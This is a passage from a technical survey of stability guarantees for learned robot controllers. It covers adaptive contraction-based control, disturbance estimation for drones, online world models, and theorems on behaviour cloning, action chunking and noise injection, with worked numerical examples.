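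Girard and colleagues compare two trajectories that switch at the same moments. In tracking, the reference switches with the plant only if the planner has the plant's switching times. Suppose a drone drops its load and the planner detects this a second later. For that second, the reference is still for the loaded drone, and the mismatch acts as a disturbance. The policy is also still the one for the loaded drone. Running it on the unloaded drone creates a third closed loop, different from the two in which policy and drone match, and this loop may not contract at all.

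A loop can spend time in non-contracting modes and still contract overall. Suppose one mode halves gaps in x₁ at each step but enlarges gaps in x₂ by 20%, and another does the reverse. Neither mode contracts, but alternating between them multiplies every gap by 0.6 every two steps. *Using Seminorms To Analyze Contraction of Switched Systems With Only Non-Contracting Modes* (2025) analyzes such systems with seminorms, which measure gaps in some directions and ignore the others. A mode can therefore contract in a seminorm without contracting in any norm. The paper's conditions for overall contraction restrict how long each mode lasts on average.

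### Adapting to unknown parameters

When the designer knows the form of the plant's equations but not their coefficients, the controller can adjust its own estimates while it runs. Engineers call this adaptive control. Lopez and Slotine (2019), in *Contraction Metrics in Adaptive Nonlinear Control*, combined it with control contraction metrics. Their plant is

dx/dt = f(x) + B(x)[u − φ(x)ᵀθ],

where f, B and the functions φ are known and the constant parameters θ are not. The unknown term acts through the same matrix B as the input, so an input with the right θ could cancel it. Engineers call such uncertainty matched. It makes the search for a metric much easier, because a metric that meets the Killing-field condition for the plant without the unknown term also works for the plant with it.

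The controller takes the contraction controller u_c for the plant without the unknown term and adds a correction based on the current estimate θ̂:

u = u_c + φᵀθ̂, dθ̂/dt = −ΓφBᵀMg.

Γ sets the speed of adaptation, and g is the direction of the geodesic at the actual state. If M is constant, g is the difference between the actual state and the reference.

To see why this works, let E be the squared distance to the reference under M, let θ̃ = θ̂ − θ be the parameter error, and add the two errors in one Lyapunov function:

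V = E + θ̃ᵀΓ⁻¹θ̃.

The error in the estimate adds 2gᵀMBφᵀθ̃ to dE/dt. The update law makes the second part of V change at a rate that cancels this term, leaving dV/dt ≤ −2λE. V therefore never increases, so the estimates stay bounded, and the integral of E over all time is at most V(0)/(2λ). The tracking error goes to zero by Lopez and Slotine's theorem.

The parameter error need not go to zero. Suppose a controller must bring a continuous-time cart, dx/dt = θx + u with θ = 2, to x = 0. The method gives u = −(1 + θ̂)x and dθ̂/dt = x² (with λ = Γ = 1). From x = 1 and θ̂ = 0, x first grows to 1.41 because the feedback is too weak, then goes to zero while θ̂ settles at 2.41. If x starts at 2 instead, θ̂ settles at 3.24. Adaptation stops when x reaches zero, so θ̂ can settle at any value that makes the feedback strong enough.

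Some references do make it possible to determine the parameter. To hold this cart at x = 1, the controller has to cancel θx exactly, so θ̂ converges to 2. But if the unknown term were θ₁x + θ₂, holding the cart at 1 would determine only the sum θ₁ + θ₂.

The theorem does not give a rate of convergence. If each parameter lies in a known range, Lopez and Slotine show that adding a damping term with gain κ gives an error bound that decays exponentially to a fixed level. For one input and M = I, this level is the width of the range divided by 2√(κλ). With κ = 50, λ = 2 and a range of width 2, it is 0.1. Quadrupling κ would halve this level but require larger inputs. The bound holds even with a fixed parameter estimate, and its derivation allows θ to change abruptly within the known ranges. However, the proof that the error goes to zero requires θ to be constant, because a change in θ can increase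 V.

Unmatched uncertainty is harder to handle because the metric may have to depend on θ. The controller must then use a metric based on its estimate θ̂, so each update to θ̂ changes how it measures distance, as a switch does. Lopez and Slotine solve the case where the unknown term is one derivative away from the input, as in some electric motors. *Universal Adaptive Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2020) goes beyond this case by using a metric for every parameter value, a reference recomputed from the current estimate, and a scaling function that adjusts the speed of adaptation.

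When the reference depends on the parameter estimate, tracking again depends on the accuracy of that estimate. Wei, McCloy and Bao, in *Adaptive Contraction-based Control of Uncertain Nonlinear Processes using Neural Networks*, designed a discrete-time controller for chemical plants, in which a network supplies a metric and a feedback gain for each parameter value. As in the drift recursion, the distance to the reference after each step is at most √(1 − β) times the previous distance, where β is the contraction rate, plus an amount proportional to the error in the reference input. With β = 0.19 the factor is 0.9, so an input error that adds 0.01 per step leaves an offset of up to 0.1. The offset disappears only as the estimate converges to the true value, which must lie in the range used to train the network.

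### Changes outside the model family

How well adaptive control works depends on what its list of functions φ can represent. Suppose the adaptive cart also receives a constant push of 0.1, which no value of θ can represent. The push keeps x slightly away from zero, so dθ̂/dt = x² never reaches zero and θ̂ grows without limit. After a day θ̂ passes 14, although the true value is still 2. Control still looks excellent at that point, because x is only about 0.007. But the feedback gain grows with θ̂, and a real control loop with any delay is stable only up to a certain gain, so the cart will eventually start to oscillate.

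Two standard remedies are to stop adapting while the error is small and to confine the estimates to known ranges. Lopez and Slotine note that their controller works with both. These remedies keep the estimates bounded, but they don't cancel the part of the change that φ cannot represent.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem in a simulation in *Guaranteed Nonlinear Tracking in the Presence of DNN-Learned Dynamics With Contraction Metrics*. A neural network had learned part of the disturbance acting on a drone that moves in a vertical plane, and Lopez and Slotine's adaptive controller had to compensate for the rest. The controller needed a set of functions to represent the network's remaining error. Nobody knew the right ones, so they used second-order polynomials. With a moderately accurate network, the controller tracked poorly, and they suspect the polynomials could not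 represent the error.

### Measuring the disturbance directly

Zhao and colleagues' own method needs no such list. Their plant is dx/dt = f(x) + B(x)(u + d(x)), with d unknown. The method runs a copy of the known equations alongside the plant. At short intervals T, it estimates the current value of d from the gap between the predicted and measured states. Given limits on the size of d and on how fast it varies with the state, they compute a bound δ on the error of this estimate. At each instant, the controller picks the smallest correction that makes the distance to the reference shrink at the rate λ for every error up to δ.

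By the theorem, the tracking error decays exponentially to zero however bad the network is, provided that the uncertainty is matched and the planned path leaves enough spare input for the corrections. The learned model mainly helps to plan better paths.

Convergence to exactly zero error is surprising when the controller knows d only to within δ. For the one-dimensional plant dx/dt = u + d, with tracking error e, the correction is −λe − δ·sign(e). The second term keeps magnitude δ however small the error is, and changes sign whenever the plant crosses the reference. Only a controller that acts continuously in time can do this. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a digital controller may slightly violate the exponential bound.

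The estimator's speed requirement is harder to meet. For an error bound of 0.1 on the simulated drone, their formula requires an update interval T of at most 2.04 × 10⁻⁷ seconds, or nearly five million updates per second. They used 500 per second because simulations had shown this to be more than enough. The guarantee for the controller they ran therefore depends on an observed error bound. The proved bound would require about 10,000 times as many updates per second.

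In the simulations, the drone flew three routes around circular obstacles, each time starting two metres from the planned start. It converged to the planned path whether it used no learned model, a moderate one or a good one. With a contraction controller that lacked the estimator, the drone strayed far from the path and sometimes hit an obstacle, except when it used the good model. The good model also lowered the path cost on all three routes, whereas the moderate model raised it on some.

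Zhao and colleagues also found that learning made the controller more tolerant of input delays, in tests at 10 and 30 milliseconds. For these tests, they smoothed the estimator's correction to the learned model with a low-pass filter. With the filter, the theoretical bound δ includes the network's largest error over the region, which brings back the problem of covering the region with samples, but they kept δ at 0.1.

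### A learned wind model inside the planner

Feedback cannot cancel any part of a disturbance that no input acts against, but a planner can allow for it. Lapandić, Xie and colleagues do this in *Meta-Learning Augmented MPC for Disturbance-Aware Motion Planning and Control of Quadrotors* for a drone that faces crosswind and the extra lift near the ground. They model the disturbance force as φ(x, x_r)a, where x_r is the reference. Before the flight, they train the network φ on data from many wind conditions so that a short list of coefficients a can describe each condition. Only a changes during the flight. They call this meta-learning, and other researchers have already flown drones with such a model.

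The MPC planner replans five times per second with the current estimate â, and a contraction controller follows the plan at 100 steps per second. The update of â uses both the tracking error, as in Lopez and Slotine's law, and the error in predicting the measured force. A third term pulls â gently toward zero, which prevents the unlimited growth seen in the cart example.

The proof uses the same type of Lyapunov function, V = eᵀMe + ãᵀP⁻¹ã, where e is the distance from the plan, ã = â − a, and the matrix P describes the current uncertainty about a. If a joint condition on M, P and φ holds, both errors decay exponentially to a fixed level. This level rises with measurement noise, the pull toward zero, the part of the force that the network cannot represent, part of what the inputs cannot cancel, and the speed at which a changes. The theorem thus allows the wind to vary, but the error bound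 is looser when the wind varies faster.

But setting the planner's distance from obstacles requires a number. To compute it, Lapandić and colleagues assume that a is almost constant and that its estimate has already settled. Their bound on the initial estimation error also assumes that the current wind appears in the training data. They argue that wind stays fairly constant during a short flight. That may be true on many days, but not during gusts, when the safety margin matters most.

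They tested the system in simulation, with a drone flying figures of eight in a constant crosswind of 12 m/s:

| Controller | Root-mean-square tracking error |
|---|---|
| MPC without a disturbance model | 0.297 |
| The same MPC, plus adaptive feedback with the network | 0.225 |
| Network in both the planner and the feedback | 0.177 |

Giving the planner information about the disturbance reduced the error by a further 21%. In a landing test, the plain MPC left a final error of 25 cm, while the full system reached the ground. Because the wind was constant, neither result shows how the system performs when the wind changes.

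### World models that learn while they run

The controllers above start from equations with a few unknown terms. A robot that learns its whole world model from experience can also keep updating it, and here the usual theorems concern regret. Regret is the learner's total prediction loss minus the total loss of the best fixed model chosen in hindsight:

Regret(T) = Σ loss(model used at step t) − Σ loss(best fixed model at step t).

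*Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (Liu, Fu et al., 2025) proves such a bound for a model that is linear in its learned weights. The model maps each state and action to D fixed features, of which only K are nonzero at a time, and predicts the change in the state. After every step, the learner updates the weights of the active features to fit all past data as well as possible. The regret after T steps is at most of order √(K²D log T), so the average regret per step goes to zero as T grows.

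One of the assumptions that Liu and colleagues call mild is severe if taken literally. It requires that, for every possible input x with feature vector φ(x), the matrix φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ lie within 1/t of the average of these matrices over the first t inputs. The matrices of any two inputs can then differ by at most 2/t, which goes to zero as t grows, so all inputs would need the same features up to sign. Liu and colleagues interpret the assumption more loosely, as a requirement to explore close to familiar data, which a robot that moves on to a new task may not do.

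The experiments are more convincing than the theorem. A simulated robot arm learned six tasks in sequence, including opening a door and pressing a button, and used its current world model to plan. The table compares the online model with neural-network models that use the same planner.

| World model | Success on all six tasks after training | Failure on the current task, averaged over training |
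|---|---|---|
| Neural network, trained on the current task only | 24.9% | 37.7% |
| Neural network, with a limited sample of old data | 61.8% | 30.8% |
| Neural network, with all old data | 73.1% | 31.0% |
| Online model | 72.9% | 27.6% |

The online model thus remembered old tasks as well as a network that kept all its data did, but only the rewards changed between tasks, and with them the states that the robot visited. Liu and colleagues deliberately kept the physics fixed, arguing that real-world physics does not change. A particular plant's dynamics do change, however, when a joint wears or a load shifts. Even a model with zero regret may then predict poorly, because regret is measured against the best fixed model. If a cart's coefficient alternates between 1.1 and 1.9, for example, the best fixed model may be 1.5, which is wrong by 0.4 at every step.

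*Adaptive World Models* (Gospodinov, Shaj and colleagues, 2024) also lets the dynamics change. It extends the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard description of an agent that sees only part of its surroundings. The extended version, the Hidden Parameter-POMDP, adds a hidden variable l that affects the next state, the observation and the reward. The agent infers l from its most recent transitions, giving more weight to the informative ones, and passes the estimate to its world model and policy. The variable l has a role like that of θ in adaptive control. But the equations are unknown, and the agent maximises expected total reward, so there is no theorem about stability or tracking.

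Gospodinov and colleagues added this mechanism to Dreamer, an agent that trains its policy on trajectories imagined by its world model. In simulation, it helped most when the goal changed. Plain Dreamer failed when a running robot's target speed varied at random between −6 and 6 m/s, but the new agent largely solved the problem. When the dynamics changed, for example through wind, ground friction or a dead motor, the two agents often performed about equally well. The new agent failed when the target speed changed every 200 steps within a run. The researchers suspect it infers the new task too slowly, and are trying an update that discounts old transitions.

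### Low regret and the error at each moment

Suppose that a closed loop contracts by ρ per step, and that the world model's prediction error w(t) acts as a disturbance. The tracking error then obeys e(t+1) ≤ ρe(t) + w(t). Adding this up over T steps gives

e(0) + e(1) + ⋯ + e(T−1) ≤ [e(0) + w(0) + ⋯ + w(T−1)]/(1 − ρ).

With contraction, a small average prediction error guarantees a small average tracking error, but it doesn't limit the largest tracking error. With ρ = 0.9, a prediction error of 0.001 at each of 1,000 steps keeps the tracking error below 0.01. If the prediction error is instead 1 at a single step and 0 at the rest, the average is the same, but the robot can be pushed a full unit off its path, which is far enough to hit the wall in a corridor with half a unit of clearance on either side.

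Such errors can also keep occurring as the model learns. Suppose the best fixed model is perfect, and the learner makes an error of size 1 only at steps 10, 10⁴, 10⁹ and so on, where the k-th exponent is k². Its regret up to step T is at most √(log₁₀ T), which is the growth that Liu and colleagues' theorem allows, yet the errors never become smaller. Without contraction, the tracking error from a single wrong prediction can keep growing even after the model has become accurate again.

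Even less can be learned about the path from average return, because it combines many steps and many runs into one number. Gospodinov and colleagues evaluate their agents by the mean return over ten runs. A robot that scores 100 in nine runs but falls over and scores 0 in the tenth has the same mean return as one that scores 90 every time.

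## Theorems on learning from demonstrations

Many robots learn their policies by imitating an expert, which may be a person or an existing controller. The expert performs the task several times, and a network learns to map each recorded state to the expert's action. This is behaviour cloning if the network only fits the recorded pairs. The tracking theorems for a known system apply to this network if its error is small everywhere in a tube around the reference. But a good expert rarely strays from the reference, so its demonstrations leave most of the tube unsampled.

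### How imitation errors compound

Let e(t) be the distance between the imitator's state and the expert's after t steps from the same start. Suppose that each step multiplies the existing gap by a and that the imitation error adds ε:

e(t+1) = a·e(t) + ε, with e(0) = 0.

This has the same form as the recursion for slow drift, except that a may now exceed 1. When a = 0.9, the gap stays below 10ε however long the run lasts, but when a = 1.1, it grows to about 16ε after ten steps and 1,164ε after 50.

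We cannot tell from low training error which of these cases applies. Suppose an expert with the policy u = −0.7x holds the cart x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) exactly at the mark, so that every demonstration records x = 0 and u = 0. The policy u = −0.1x fits these data just as well, but it multiplies gaps by 1.1 at each step, whereas the expert's policy halves them.

Suppose the closed loop formed by the imitator and the plant is exponentially incrementally stable, so that the gap between two trajectories with different starting states shrinks as Cρᵗ and the effect of any change to the input fades at the same rate. The expert's trajectory is a run of this loop with each action corrected by the imitation error at the expert's state. If no error exceeds ε, the imitator's trajectory from the same starting state stays within Cε/(1 − ρ) of the expert's. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions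 are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove a version of this result for costs. If the imitator's policy has Lipschitz constant L, its expected extra cost is at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times its total expected error at the expert's states. Held-out demonstrations are enough to estimate that error, but they cannot confirm that the imitator's loop is stable, and a designer who does not know the plant cannot check this either.

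A more natural assumption is that the expert's loop is stable. The imitator's trajectory is then a disturbed run of the expert's loop, and the disturbances are the imitation errors at states the imitator visits, where no data exist. In the cart example, the expert's loop is very stable, but the imitator under u = −0.1x still diverges after any small push because the imitation error grows with x.

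### Adding derivatives or stabilising controllers

In *TaSIL*, Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues (2022) assume a stable expert and derive how closely the imitator must match it. Let γ be the function that bounds the effect of a disturbance in the definition of incremental input-to-state stability. If the two policies differ by at most γ⁻¹(r) at every state within r of the expert's trajectory, the imitator stays within r of that trajectory. For the cart under its expert, γ(w) = 2w, so the policies may differ by at most r/2 at distance r. The imitator's slope must therefore be within 0.5 of the expert's slope of −0.7, so a slope of −0.1 does not meet the condition.

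TaSIL (Taylor series imitation learning) trains the network to match both the expert's actions and the derivatives of the expert's policy at the demonstrated states. The derivatives can be computed directly if the expert is itself a network or a formula. Otherwise TaSIL approximates them by finite differences, which requires the expert's actions at slightly shifted states. A person guiding a robot arm by hand would find it hard to supply those actions.

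Pfrommer and colleagues also prove that plain behaviour cloning is enough if γ(w) goes to zero faster than w. Most plants don't meet this condition. For example, a push of size w moves the cart by w in a single step, so γ(w) cannot be smaller than w.

In *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning*, Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2023) do not assume that the expert is stable. A demonstrator may pass an obstacle on the left one time and on the right the next, which no stable policy would do. Block and colleagues assume instead that an algorithm can supply each demonstration with a feedback controller that stabilises the plant around it. LQR gains computed along the path are an example, but computing them requires a differentiable simulator. The imitator is a diffusion model, a network that generates a sample by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. It outputs short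 sequences of these feedback controllers rather than actions alone.

During training, Block and colleagues add random noise to the recorded states but not to the actions, which is common practice. More unusually, they also add the same noise to the observed state when the policy runs. The probabilities of going left and right then change gradually from state to state, even where the expert's choice changes abruptly.

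Let H be the number of steps, and let S be the total distance between the expert's and the imitator's distributions of actions, summed over the steps. The theorem bounds the probability that the two trajectories ever differ by ε or more:

probability ≤ K(Hε + S/ε²),

where K depends on the stability of the supplied controllers. Nothing here grows exponentially with H, but the requirement is still severe. With K = 1, H = 100 and ε = 0.001, keeping the probability below 20% requires S to be less than 10⁻⁷.

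In a simulation of a drone in a vertical plane, Block and colleagues compared policies trained on one to ten demonstrations. Training on one demonstration with feedback gains and strong noise gave better results than training on ten with neither, although performance varied widely across the five training runs. Without the gains, adding noise quickly made the policy worse.

### Two plants that look the same in the data

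Both methods need something besides demonstrations, and Simchowitz and colleagues prove that demonstrations alone are not enough in general. Their learner receives n demonstrations of H steps each from a deterministic expert. It does not know the plant and cannot interact further with it or the expert. The plant looks easy to control because it is smooth and exponentially incrementally stable, both with the expert's feedback and without feedback.

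The proof rests on two linear plants with state (p, q) and actions (u₁, u₂). For one value of the free parameter in the construction, they are as follows, with p⁺ and q⁺ denoting the next state:

| | Plant | Its expert |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | p⁺ = 1.4p + 0.6q + u₁, q⁺ = −0.6p + 0.2q + u₂ | u₁ = −1.4p − 0.6q, u₂ = 0.6p |
| Pair 2 | p⁺ = −0.9p + 0.6q + u₁, q⁺ = 0.2q + u₂ | u₁ = 0.9p − 0.6q, u₂ = 0 |

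Without feedback, plant 1 has the eigenvalue 0.8 twice, and plant 2 has −0.9 and 0.2, so both are stable. Both experts produce the same closed loop, p⁺ = 0 and q⁺ = 0.2q. If a demonstration starts with p = 0, then p stays at zero and both experts choose u₁ = −0.6q and u₂ = 0, so the recorded data are identical.

A smooth deterministic policy is almost linear near the origin. To match the demonstrations, it must have the form u₁ = kp − 0.6q there, with some slope k that the data do not determine. Each step then multiplies a gap in p by 1.4 + k on plant 1 and by k − 0.9 on plant 2. Gaps shrink on plant 1 only if k is between −2.4 and −0.4, and on plant 2 only if k is between −0.1 and 1.9, so no slope shrinks them on both. The best compromise, k = −0.25, makes gaps grow by 15% per step on either plant, or by a factor of about 1,080 in 50 steps.

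Taking no action would have been safe on both plants, but copying the term −0.6q is harmful. On plant 1, p would grow by 40% per step by itself, but a positive p lowers q, and a negative q then lowers p. The action −0.6q cancels the effect of q on p. Expert 1 can safely cancel it because the term −1.4p controls p directly, but the demonstrations never show that term in use.

The argument also needs a source of initial error, because a learner could copy a linear policy exactly from a few noiseless demonstrations. Simchowitz and colleagues add a second region of the state space where the expert's action is an unknown nonlinear function of the state, and half of the demonstrations start there. The expert's first action takes the state exactly to the origin, but the imitator's first action misses it by the estimation error εₙ, in the direction of p. If the function has m variables and s bounded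 derivatives, εₙ is n^(−s/m). With m = 4 and s = 2, for example, 10,000 demonstrations reduce the error to 0.01, ignoring constant factors.

### The lower bounds

The table gives the lower bounds for this family of problems and for a related one with unstable plants. In both families, some algorithm achieves an error of order εₙ on the expert's states. L limits the slope of the imitator's policy, and M limits its curvature.

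| Theorem | Plant without feedback | Imitators covered | Execution error is at least (up to constants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stable | Smooth and deterministic, or smooth plus noise that is the same in every state | The smaller of 1.05ᴴεₙ and 1/(ML²) |
| 2 | Stable | As in theorem 1 | Nearly the same bound, reached with at least a fixed probability |
| 3 | Stable | Smooth on average, with noise that may depend on the state | The smaller of 1.05ᴴεₙ and a power of εₙ with exponent below 1 |
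| 4 | May be unstable | All | The smaller of 2ᴴεₙ and 1 |

The ratio of execution error to error on the expert's states is thus at least e^(cH), for some positive constant c, until it reaches the cap. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 for H = 100 steps and 17,000 for H = 200.

These bounds are worst-case, meaning that every learning algorithm fails on at least one pair of expert and plant in the family, though it may do well on others. They apply to behaviour cloning and to offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed data set and rewards. The bounds don't hold if the learner knows the plant, because it can then search only among policies that stabilise the plant.

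Theorem 3 is weaker than it may look, because its error measure emphasises rare, large failures and the compounding happens only with low probability. A simpler plant, x⁺ = ±ρx + u, where ρ > 1 is known but the sign is not, shows how randomness can help. Any smooth deterministic policy that keeps the origin fixed multiplies small errors by at least ρ for one of the two signs. But a policy that chooses u = ρx or u = −ρx at random, with equal probability, has an even chance at each step of bringing the state exactly to zero. The chance that it hasn't done so after ten steps is about one in a thousand, although in that case the error has grown by a factor of (2ρ)¹⁰. Alternating between the two actions reaches zero within two steps.

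Theorem 4 rules out such tricks when the plant may be unstable, even for policies that use the whole history. An initial error of one millionth reaches order one within about 20 steps. The theorem holds only for run lengths H up to ½e^(d/8), where d is the number of state variables, so a run of 100 steps requires at least 43 state variables.

### Demonstrations that cover a region

In all of these constructions, the demonstrations omit the expert's responses to the deviations that matter. Theorem 5 of Simchowitz and colleagues covers demonstrations that include them. It assumes that at each step after the first, the demonstrated states are spread over a region with a smoothly varying probability density. If the expert's loop is exponentially incrementally stable and both policies are smooth, behaviour cloning then works even on a plant that is unstable without feedback. The bound on the execution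 error is proportional to H and to C²/(1 − ρ)², and grows only polynomially with the number of state variables.

In the cart example, demonstrations that scatter by about 0.1 around the mark let training detect that the policy u = −0.1x has the wrong slope, because it differs from the expert's policy by 0.06 at x = 0.1. For smooth policies, a small average error over a small region implies a small error throughout most of it, which is the tube condition from *TaSIL*. The expert no longer has to supply derivatives because they can be inferred from the spread of the data.

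### Random actions beat trained policies

Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a version of their stable plant with four state variables. They trained each policy on 8,192 demonstrations and ran it from 80 starting states for up to 32 steps. They scored each policy by its largest deviation in the direction of p, where the expert stays at zero. In the linear part of this plant, a policy that ignores p multiplies deviations by 1.125 per step, or by about 43 over 32 steps.

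The error of behaviour cloning with an ordinary network grew as predicted. Its closed-loop deviation even increased during training while its error on held-out demonstrations fell, so choosing a version of the network by validation error alone would have meant keeping the wrong one. A diffusion policy did better, as did Block and colleagues' method of adding noise at execution. Diffusion policies that executed four or eight actions at a time without feedback did better still, and their errors did not grow exponentially.

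Random actions caused larger deviations at first but did best in the end, because the plant's own stability kept the deviations from accumulating. The score measures only how far the robot drifts in one direction, and a robot that acts at random does not perform the task. But the result shows that the trained policies' feedback caused the instability.

### Executing several actions without feedback

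Many recent robot policies predict a chunk of several actions and execute it before looking at the state again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can be the right choice on a stable plant, although control engineers usually warn against it because open-loop execution leaves disturbances uncorrected.

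Their imitator has a policy and a model of the plant, and it computes the next ℓ actions by simulating the policy on the model. The theorem assumes that the simulated loop and the real plant without feedback are both exponentially incrementally stable, with constants C and ρ. Now compare two runs that start a chunk with a gap δ between their states. Since the simulated loop is stable, the actions planned for i steps later differ by at most LCρⁱδ, where L is the policy's Lipschitz constant. The real plant then damps the effect of each difference over the rest of the chunk. Adding everything up gives

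gap at the end of the chunk ≤ [Cρ^ℓ + C²Lℓρ^(ℓ−1)]δ.

If the chunk is long enough, the bracket is below 1 and the gap shrinks from chunk to chunk. Zhang and colleagues require ℓ to exceed log(poly(L, C))/log(1/ρ), where poly is some polynomial. Gaps then shrink at the rate √ρ per step. The result does not require the model to resemble the plant.

The two indistinguishable plants illustrate this. Suppose the learner controls plant 1 but wrongly uses the model and expert of pair 2. With feedback at every step, it multiplies a gap in p by 1.4 + 0.9 = 2.3 each time. With chunks of 20 actions, it makes this mistake only once per chunk. The model predicts that p is zero after the first action, so the remaining actions don't try to correct p, and the gap shrinks because the plant itself is stable. The gap first grows to about 3.1 times its original size, then falls to 0.38 times that size by the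 end of the chunk. With chunks shorter than 15 actions, the gap would still be larger at the end of the chunk than at the start.

The required chunks, which Zhang and colleagues describe as short, are short only if the plant contracts quickly. With C = L = 1, the bracket above falls below 1 at ℓ = 3 for ρ = 0.5, at ℓ = 35 for ρ = 0.9 and at ℓ = 645 for ρ = 0.99. At 20 actions per second, these chunks last 0.15 seconds, 1.75 seconds and about 32 seconds.

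If the chunk is long enough, their Theorem 1 bounds the imitator's total squared deviation from the expert by a constant times its squared error on the expert's states. The constant does not depend on the length of the run. The robot must execute the chunk; predicting many actions but replanning after the first does not give this guarantee.

Executing actions in chunks is harmful when the plant is unstable. With chunks of 20 actions, the cart's offset would grow 38-fold before the policy could next correct it, just as it would with no policy at all.

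### Chunks in simulated manipulation

Zhang and colleagues first repeated the test on the stable counterexample, using 100 demonstrations of 64 steps. Policies with chunks of 1 to 16 actions all reached a training error of at most 10⁻⁶. Errors still compounded exponentially when the policy received feedback at every step, but longer chunks suppressed the compounding.

Zhang and colleagues then ran tests on tool_hang, a difficult task in the simulated robot manipulation benchmark robomimic. Chunks are usually thought to succeed because they help when the robot cannot see the full state, or when human demonstrators pause and vary their strategy. To rule out these explanations, they used a trained deterministic policy as the expert and gave the imitators the full state. The imitators learned from 100 demonstrations and predicted 4 to 32 actions at a time. For each setting, they trained three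 models and tested each in 50 runs.

Success rose sharply when the robot executed slightly longer chunks of actions. It fell for the longest chunks, as expected, because 32 actions take about 1.6 seconds without feedback. The number of actions executed mattered more than the number predicted. A fast low-level controller tracked the positions that the policies commanded, so the plant they acted on was already stable. Chunks performed very badly in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner without such a controller.

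This agrees with the theory, but the theorem did not strictly cover the policies tested, because they predicted sequences of actions directly, without a model that they provably stabilise. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the network's structure may have a similar effect.

### Adding noise while the expert acts

Theorem 4 of Simchowitz and colleagues implies that, if the plant is unstable and the learner has no other knowledge of it, the only option is to change the data. Zhang and colleagues do this by adding noise to the expert's action π*(x) in half of the demonstrations. The plant then receives π*(x) + σz, where z is random noise of length at most 1 and σ sets its strength. The data set still records the clean action π*(x), so the network learns how the expert recovers from the noise.

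The noise works because it enters the plant where the imitator's errors will. The expert's closed loop spreads both in the same way, so the directions in which errors grow most also receive the most data. For small noise, the covariance of the resulting deviations is proportional to σ²W, where W is the controllability Gramian, a matrix that sums the effects of all past inputs on the current state. For the cart under its expert, W = 1 + ¼ + 1/16 + ⋯ = 4/3. Noise with standard deviation 0.1 therefore scatters the cart by about 0.115 around the mark, which is enough to expose the faulty policy u = −0.1x.

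Their Theorem 2 assumes smooth dynamics, smooth policies and a stable expert loop, but the plant may be unstable. For a run of T steps, with noise of scale σ below a limit set by the smoothness, the total squared deviation is at most a constant times T/σ² times the squared imitation error on the mixed data. The factor multiplying the imitation error thus grows linearly with T instead of exponentially. Unlike DAgger, in which the expert labels states visited by the learned policy, this method collects all its data in one round.

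The undisturbed half of the data is also necessary. Suppose the expert cancels any deviation in one step. If every demonstration contains noise and there are many input variables, nearly all the recorded states lie at a distance of about σ from the intended path. A smooth imitator can then fit the data and still be wrong on the path itself. Zhang and colleagues prove that the resulting squared error can be of order σ⁴, even with perfect training.

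They tested noise injection on HalfCheetah and on Humanoid, a simulated walking figure. The experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning, and each run lasted 300 steps. On HalfCheetah, strong enough noise did much better than plain behaviour cloning. It performed about as well as DAgger and as DART, which adapts the noise to the learner's errors, although both collected data in five rounds. Noise with σ = 1 changed each action by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1 and still helped when the labels were clean, but recording the noisy actions as labels ruined the policy.

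On Humanoid, noise made the expert fall in some runs, ending them early. Zhang and colleagues set the strongest noise level so that they still collected 80% of the possible steps. A fall in a simulator loses only data, but few owners of a real humanoid would accept falls during data collection. The researchers note that equal noise in all directions may be unsuitable for highly dexterous robots.

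### How artificial are the counterexamples?

Plants designed to deceive a learner may reveal little about real robots. Simchowitz and colleagues argue that these plants cannot be dismissed as pathological merely because the usual assumptions about the learner fail, since they are smooth, stable and, at their core, linear with two state variables. They also cite earlier experiments in which Adam Block and others attributed the difficulty of behaviour cloning to feedback between the plant and an imperfect policy rather than to instability of the plant itself.

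The experiments of Zhang and colleagues add some support because they use HalfCheetah and robomimic, which nobody designed as counterexamples. In both, a change suggested by the stability analysis improved the policy, and action chunking failed where the theory predicts it should. But better scores don't establish that errors were growing exponentially before the change. Measured rates of error growth in manipulation policies are more direct evidence on that point.

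The construction is least realistic in assuming that the demonstrations never deviate in the critical direction. Human hands shake and sensors are noisy, so real data have some spread, but it may be too small to help. If the cart's demonstrations scatter by only 0.001 around the mark, the faulty policy u = −0.1x differs from the expert's by about 0.0006, which is easily lost in the training error. Demonstrations with small errors and good recoveries can therefore be more useful for training than very precise ones.

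## Local linearisations of learned models away from the training data

An imitator can copy an expert's actions almost perfectly and still respond wrongly to a small deviation. Similarly, a world model can predict well and still have a badly wrong Jacobian, even in the middle of its training data, because training usually only compares predicted states with the states the plant reached. This matters for LQR and contraction metrics, which rely on the model's Jacobian.

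### Small prediction errors and wrong slopes

Without input, the cart's next state is 1.2x. Suppose a network has learned the function

1.2x − 0.01 sin(50x).

The model and the plant never differ by more than 0.01. But at x = 0 the sine term has a slope of 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, so the model's slope is 0.7 and the plant's is 1.2. In ten steps, an offset of 0.001 shrinks to 0.00003 under the model but grows sixfold, to 0.006, on the plant.

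The error carries over to a controller designed from this linearisation. With weights of 0.1 on x² and 1 on u², LQR for the slope 0.7 gives about u = −0.10x, because a stable system needs little feedback. Under this controller, the real cart's offset grows by a factor of 1.10 at each step. For the correct slope, the same weights give u = −0.49x, and the offset shrinks to 0.71 times its previous value at each step.

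*Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics* (2026) recommends computing the eigenvalues of a learned one-step map's Jacobian, because they govern how errors grow when the model runs on its own predictions. For the sine model at x = 0, the eigenvalue is 0.7, which looks stable. It has to be compared with the plant's value to reveal the problem.

Extra smoothness would rule the example out. Let e(x) be the difference between model and plant, with |e| ≤ ε, and suppose that its second derivative is at most κ in size. By Taylor's theorem, for any step h,

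|e(x+h) − e(x−h) − 2h·e′(x)| ≤ κh².

The first two terms differ by at most 2ε, so |e′(x)| ≤ ε/h + κh/2. The best choice, h = √(2ε/κ), gives

|e′(x)| ≤ √(2εκ).

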